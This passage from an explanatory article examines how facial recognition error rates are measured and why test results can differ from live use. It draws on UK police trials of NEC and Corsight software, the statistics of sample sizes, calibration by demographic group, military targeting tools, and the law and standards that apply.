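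Test volunteers are also rarely related to anyone on the watchlist, but a wanted man's brother may well walk past a camera in their neighbourhood, as Shaun Thompson did. Mansfield's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs had similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, above the threshold of 0.64 that London's police use.

Even if the FNIR and FPIR stay the same, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) can be much lower in use than in a test if mated searches make up a smaller share of all searches. Mansfield's trial had equal numbers of mated and non-mated searches. With an FNIR of 11% and an FPIR of 0.017%, more than 99.9% of alerts in such a test would be correct. On a street where one passer-by in 10,000 is on the watchlist, about 34% of alerts would be correct.

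Finally, people react to the system. Mansfield's volunteers had instructions not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and Mansfield acknowledges in a footnote that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces. Grother distinguishes evasion, in which someone tries not to match their own earlier photograph, from spoofing, in which they try to match another person's. Evasion raises the FNIR and spoofing raises the FMR. A militant who lends his phone to his brother can cause both errors at once, because the system loses him and identifies his brother as him. The difference between test and use may grow as people learn what the system detects.

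### Stored images, staged scenarios and live operation

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, covers three kinds of test. In a *technology evaluation*, testers run an algorithm on stored images, as NIST does. They can repeat the test exactly, compare algorithms fairly and run millions of searches. But this kind of test doesn't measure how often a camera fails to capture a usable face, or what an officer does with an alert.

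A *scenario evaluation* tests a complete system on volunteers in a staged setting, so it includes the effects of cameras, lighting and movement. Because the testers know who everyone is, they can measure both misses and false matches. But the volunteers are usually few and cooperative.

In an *operational evaluation*, testers observe the system in real use, so the conditions are right. They can estimate precision by checking the alerts, but because they don't know who most of the people are, they can't count the wanted people the system missed.

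Police have sometimes described ordinary operations as trials. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes a study of ten Metropolitan Police "operational" trials between 2016 and 2019, in which police looked for people they actually wanted instead of volunteers. The study also included criticism of 69 trials in South Wales. Computer Weekly reports that researchers who evaluated the South Wales trials could not quantify any effect on crime prevention.

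### The 2023 trial of British live systems

Mansfield's trial for the National Physical Laboratory combined all three kinds of test. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers (acting extras and police cadets) mingled with the crowds at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Together they walked past the cameras about 4,000 times and had a barcode scanned after each walk.

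The police left the volunteers off the live watchlist so that alerts for them would not interrupt police work. The laboratory instead replayed the video through the police's software, NEC's NeoFace V4, against about 178,000 custody images. It ran the footage once with the volunteers' photographs added, to count misses, and once without them, to count false matches.

The table shows the results. For the last column, Mansfield divided the measured FPIR by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 images, a more realistic size at the time.

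| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR, 178,000 images | Estimated FPIR, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,100 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 11% | 0.30% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 21% | none seen | below 1 in 25,000 |

The division assumes that false matches rise in proportion to the size of the watchlist. NIST found in 2019 that this does not hold for some search algorithms, including NEC's. If NeoFace V4 behaved like those, the FPIR at 0.60 would be nearer 1 in 400 than 1 in 7,100. Replaying the footage against a list of 10,000 would have shown whether the assumption holds for NeoFace V4.

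At a threshold of 0.60 with looser face detection, the system missed Black women on 17% of their walks and Asian women on 9%. Mansfield considered the system equitable if differences between groups were not statistically significant, and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value for Black women compared with everyone else was 0.051, so that difference did not count as significant.

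The system also missed 16% of walks by people under 21, compared with 7% for those over 42. But most of the youngest volunteers came on the most crowded day. On that day the system missed 23% of walks by people shorter than 170 cm and 9% of walks by taller people, probably because the crowd hid shorter people. The age difference may therefore be partly due to height and crowding.

At a threshold of 0.60, there were too few false matches to compare groups. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one false match, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher.

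Big Brother Watch (2023) responded that the trial confirmed significant race and sex biases, even if police could use settings to mitigate them. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent testing but wanted more oversight (*Greater public understanding and oversight still required*, 2023).

Mansfield acknowledged several limits. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, while police may have only an old mugshot, and no officers reviewed the alerts. In a separate test of investigative searches, the software ranked the right person first every time, but the photographers had generally retaken blurred pictures. Written evidence to the UK Parliament also criticises such tests in general for using unrealistically good images and leaving out the people who handle the results.

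The police summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, states that investigative searches showed "no demographic performance variation". That is true only of finding people whose photographs were in the gallery. In those searches, 17 volunteers scored 0.56 or more against a stranger's photograph, and 11 of them were Black and two were white.

### Two answers about Essex

Essex Police began regular live deployments with Corsight's software in August 2024. The force had said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above", according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That figure came from Mansfield's trial of NEC's software and could not be applied to Corsight's, which uses thresholds such as 55.

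The force then commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past its cameras during live deployments in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that false matches were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If everyone in the sample had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

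Essex Police paused its deployments and waited for a second study. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers replayed the 2022 footage through Corsight's software. The software recognised 89% of the volunteers at the same threshold of 55. The estimated FPIR for a watchlist of 18,000 images was 1 in 5,700.

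The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, but it based that judgment on only seven false alerts, involving three people. The published rates imply that five of the alerts were for one Black woman, whom the system wrongly flagged on five of her ten walks. At a threshold of 50, Black women had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2.67% against the full list of 180,000 images, and white volunteers had no false alerts. The laboratory did not consider the software equitable at that threshold with a list of 18,000 images.

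The local data ethics committee advised the force to bring the two teams together to explain why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). A likely reason is that the laboratory used watchlist photographs taken the same day and footage from other forces' cameras. Its test is better for comparing Corsight with NEC, but the Cambridge study is a better guide to how many wanted people Essex's cameras would miss.

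Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026) states that neither study found evidence that the software "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". This is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge team's view that chance alone was unlikely to explain four Black people out of six. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against setting the threshold above 55, which would miss more offenders, or below 50 without exceptional need. He thought lowering it from 55 to 51 was not necessarily worthwhile, because it would find another 1.7% of wanted people but add 0.23 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

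Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026 at a threshold of 55. A company announcement later reported no false matches in 353,000 scanned faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

The laboratory has now tested software from NEC, Cognitec and Corsight on essentially the same volunteers, which makes comparisons between the three products fairer. It also means that the results for Black women in all three tests come from the same 60 people.

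### How many searches are enough?

Suppose a system makes no false matches in n independent non-mated searches. If its true FPIR is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the FPIR is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 searches with no false matches. If any false match occurs, they need more searches.

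| False matches seen | Searches needed to show an FPIR below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

These numbers apply to each group separately. Showing the same for women and men of three ethnic groups would take 180,000 clean searches.

A system that meets the requirement can also fail the test. With a true FPIR of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 searches without a false positive. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true FPIR of about 1 in 300,000.

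Repeated walks by the same person are not independent, because some faces are much more prone to false matches than others. In the Corsight test at 55, the laboratory's margin of error was twice what 4,000 independent walks would give. The walks therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 different people each walking past once.

At a threshold of 63, no volunteer had a false alert. The 60 Black women made about 600 walks, so the upper bound on their false-alert rate is 0.5% if every walk counts as independent and about 5% if each woman counts once. Scaling from 180,000 images down to 18,000 reduces those bounds to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. Police guidance suggests that the false positive identification rate should be below 1 in 1,000, which lies between the two bounds, so the absence of false alerts does not clearly show that the software meets the guidance for Black women.

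Testing with an oversized watchlist can reduce the number of searches needed. If false matches rise in proportion to the list, an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 on a list of 10,000 corresponds to about 1 in 560 on a list of 180,000. Testers then need only about 1,700 searches per group with no false match, though the searches must still cover many different people.

Records of live use provide far larger samples. If there were no false matches in 353,000 scans, the upper bound on the false-match rate would be about 1 in 118,000, assuming that the scans were independent and officers recognised every false alert. But that bound applies only to the average rate across everyone who walked past, and nobody recorded which groups they belonged to.

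### A test plan

An agency should begin by testing the system on images from its own cameras, taken in bad weather and crowds as well as good conditions, and comparing them with photographs as old as those in its gallery. It must also count the faces that the software fails to detect. Geradts found that a commercial system at its default setting detected no face in 22% of the test images, mostly those with small faces. Changing one setting reduced this to 3.3%. Leaving out undetected faces would have made the system look much better than it was.

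The agency should then set the threshold by searching its actual gallery for people who aren't in it. Mansfield suggests that police could use stored photographs of volunteers to check a particular watchlist before each deployment. The agency should choose the threshold with one set of people and measure the error rates with another, because the threshold may happen to suit the first set and produce fewer errors on it than on other people.

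An agency should test its reviewers together with the algorithm they will use. Edakoth and colleagues found that people catch more false matches from some algorithms than from others, and fewer when the threshold is strict, so an agency can't combine an algorithm's published error rate with a reviewer's score on some other test. It needs to know how often the reviewer and algorithm together would lead to a wrong stop or arrest.

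Planted cases can reveal errors that live records miss. Volunteers on the watchlist could walk past the cameras on ordinary shifts, without the operators knowing when, and so could volunteers who closely resemble someone on it. The Cambridge study shows that a force can test with watchlisted volunteers during a real deployment. Officers would need a quick way to confirm that a person is a volunteer.

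The results should give the number of people and searches for every group, along with the errors of each kind and the margin of uncertainty. The agency should decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate and test enough people to rule out a larger one, rather than rely on a lack of statistical significance.

A system should be tested again after a new version of the software is installed, the camera is changed or the gallery becomes much larger. Essex Police told its ethics committee that poor watchlist images had caused most of its false matches and that its supplier had changed the system to reject such images. The supplier also adjusted the software to reduce the difference between groups. If it did so after both studies, neither study covers the software now in use. Essex Police says its revised procedure adds quarterly reviews of positive interventions. Such reviews can't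 detect people the system missed.

The agency also needs rules for when to stop using the system, written before anyone has a stake in the decision. British police chiefs raised the threshold for the Police National Database when they learned of bias, then lowered it again when forces complained about losing leads. According to DIGIT, police and crime commissioners later said it was "more by luck than design" that no known case had caused harm.

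Suppose a force expects one false alert per 100,000 faces and scans 100,000 faces a week. It could pause and investigate after any week with four or more false alerts, which would happen by chance in only about 2% of weeks. Even if nothing were wrong, the force would still have about a 63% chance of at least one pause in a year. It could demand stronger evidence before pausing, but it would then take longer to notice a real fault.

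### Artificial faces and calibration by group

Real test images with known identities are scarce, especially from security cameras, and European privacy law restricts collecting them. Artificial faces avoid both problems, and testers can generate as many as they need for any group. Tests with artificial faces can show which groups a system is likely to perform worse on, but Geradts's results indicate that they don't reliably show how much worse, because the size of the difference depended on the image generator.

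Artificial images may be more useful for calibration, the conversion of similarity scores into likelihood ratios. Geradts learned a conversion from artificial camera stills and applied it to real surveillance images of 130 people. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than no evidence, its error was 0.020, compared with 0.018 for a conversion learned from the real images. But Geradts had chosen this combination of methods after comparing several. Another combination gave 4% to 7% of pairs of different people a likelihood ratio that wrongly favoured a match. The 130 people were mostly Croatian, so the experiment can't show whether the conversion works equally well for different groups.

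A laboratory could use a separate conversion for each group. This would correct likelihood ratios that are too high on average for Indonesian faces, for example, but it would not make the algorithm better at telling two Indonesian people apart. It also did not improve overall performance in Geradts's tests. Someone must also decide which group a suspect belongs to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that many people have mixed ancestry and that studies define groups differently.

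Another method needs no group labels. The software compares the probe with a fixed set of other faces and adjusts its scores according to how high those comparisons score. On artificial video, one version reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' false match rates from 33 to 12 and the miss rate from 53% to 30%, but it did not narrow the gap between women and men. The method is promising, but an agency would still have to measure the result on real people from each group.

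### Why war defeats much of this

Most of the plan depends on finding out afterwards who a person was, which seldom happens in war. An army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter, and it learns even less about the people its software did not flag.

The other shifts are also more severe. People switch phones when they learn that an army is tracking them, and bombing changes where they live, whom they call and how they travel. A test from the first month of a war may no longer reflect how people behave in the third.

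An army could use several substitutes, each of which measures only part of the error.

| Substitute | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide known fighters from the software during training, then see whether it finds them | Misses | They may be unusual, because the army has already found them |
| Check the ratings of people whom outsiders can confirm are civilians | False positives | Aid workers and doctors may be easier to recognise as civilians than police officers are |
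| Have separate analysts judge a random sample without seeing the ratings | Precision, and misses if the sample includes unmarked people | Both may rely on the same mistaken informer |
| Stage an exercise in which volunteers swap phones and move between houses | Errors of place | Volunteers are not in danger |
| Investigate after strikes | Actual harm | Covers only the people attacked, and evidence may be lost |

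The NSA used the first method to test SKYNET, with seven couriers. The second method would take few resources, and the errors it found would be hard to dismiss. After SKYNET gave Al Jazeera's bureau chief a high score, the NSA should at least have checked how it rated other journalists.

Software that produces no false positives in a test could still make many errors in use. If it marked none of 3,000 confirmed civilians, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly mark 500 of 500,000 civilians, and the number could be higher if the 3,000 were easier cases than the rest.

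Separate analysts would provide the best evidence on whether the software gives people the wrong status, but they would need to use sources that the software doesn't. They would also need to look at people it didn't mark, which those who checked Lavender did not do. Of these methods, only an exercise tests phone tracking before anyone dies. Investigations are still necessary because only they examine real strikes, but their results come after people have been killed.

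### What law and standards require

ISO/IEC 19795 explains how to run a biometric test and report the results. It does not set a maximum error rate, so a report that follows the standard may describe a very poor system.

Britain's *public sector equality duty* requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Essex research and expertise informs facial recognition judgement* reports that the court found a breach of human rights and an inadequate legal basis. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A police force therefore can't rely on a supplier's assurances alone, but the duty does not specify which test to run or what result would be good enough.

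Police forces gather different kinds of evidence. Essex Police (2026) lists evidence that includes the Cambridge study, an internal review of a false alert, and US government test results that the supplier provided during procurement.

The closest Britain has to a limit is the College of Policing's guidance that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) should be below 1 in 1,000 in most live deployments. Essex Police calls this a "national requirement", while the National Physical Laboratory says the guidance suggests it. The guideline is also lenient, since a system that just met it would have produced about 38 false alerts on the busiest day of the 2022 trial, when about 38,000 people walked towards the cameras. The data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends that all forces routinely test for bias.

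The European Union's AI Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. Under Article 10, training and test data for such systems must be as representative as possible, and developers must examine the data for bias. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

In the United States, NIST's tests are voluntary. An April 2025 White House memorandum required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but it did not bind state or local police.

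Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. It does not prescribe a test or an error rate, and states need not publish their reviews. A state might decide that software that only recommends whom to attack is an intelligence tool and needs no review.
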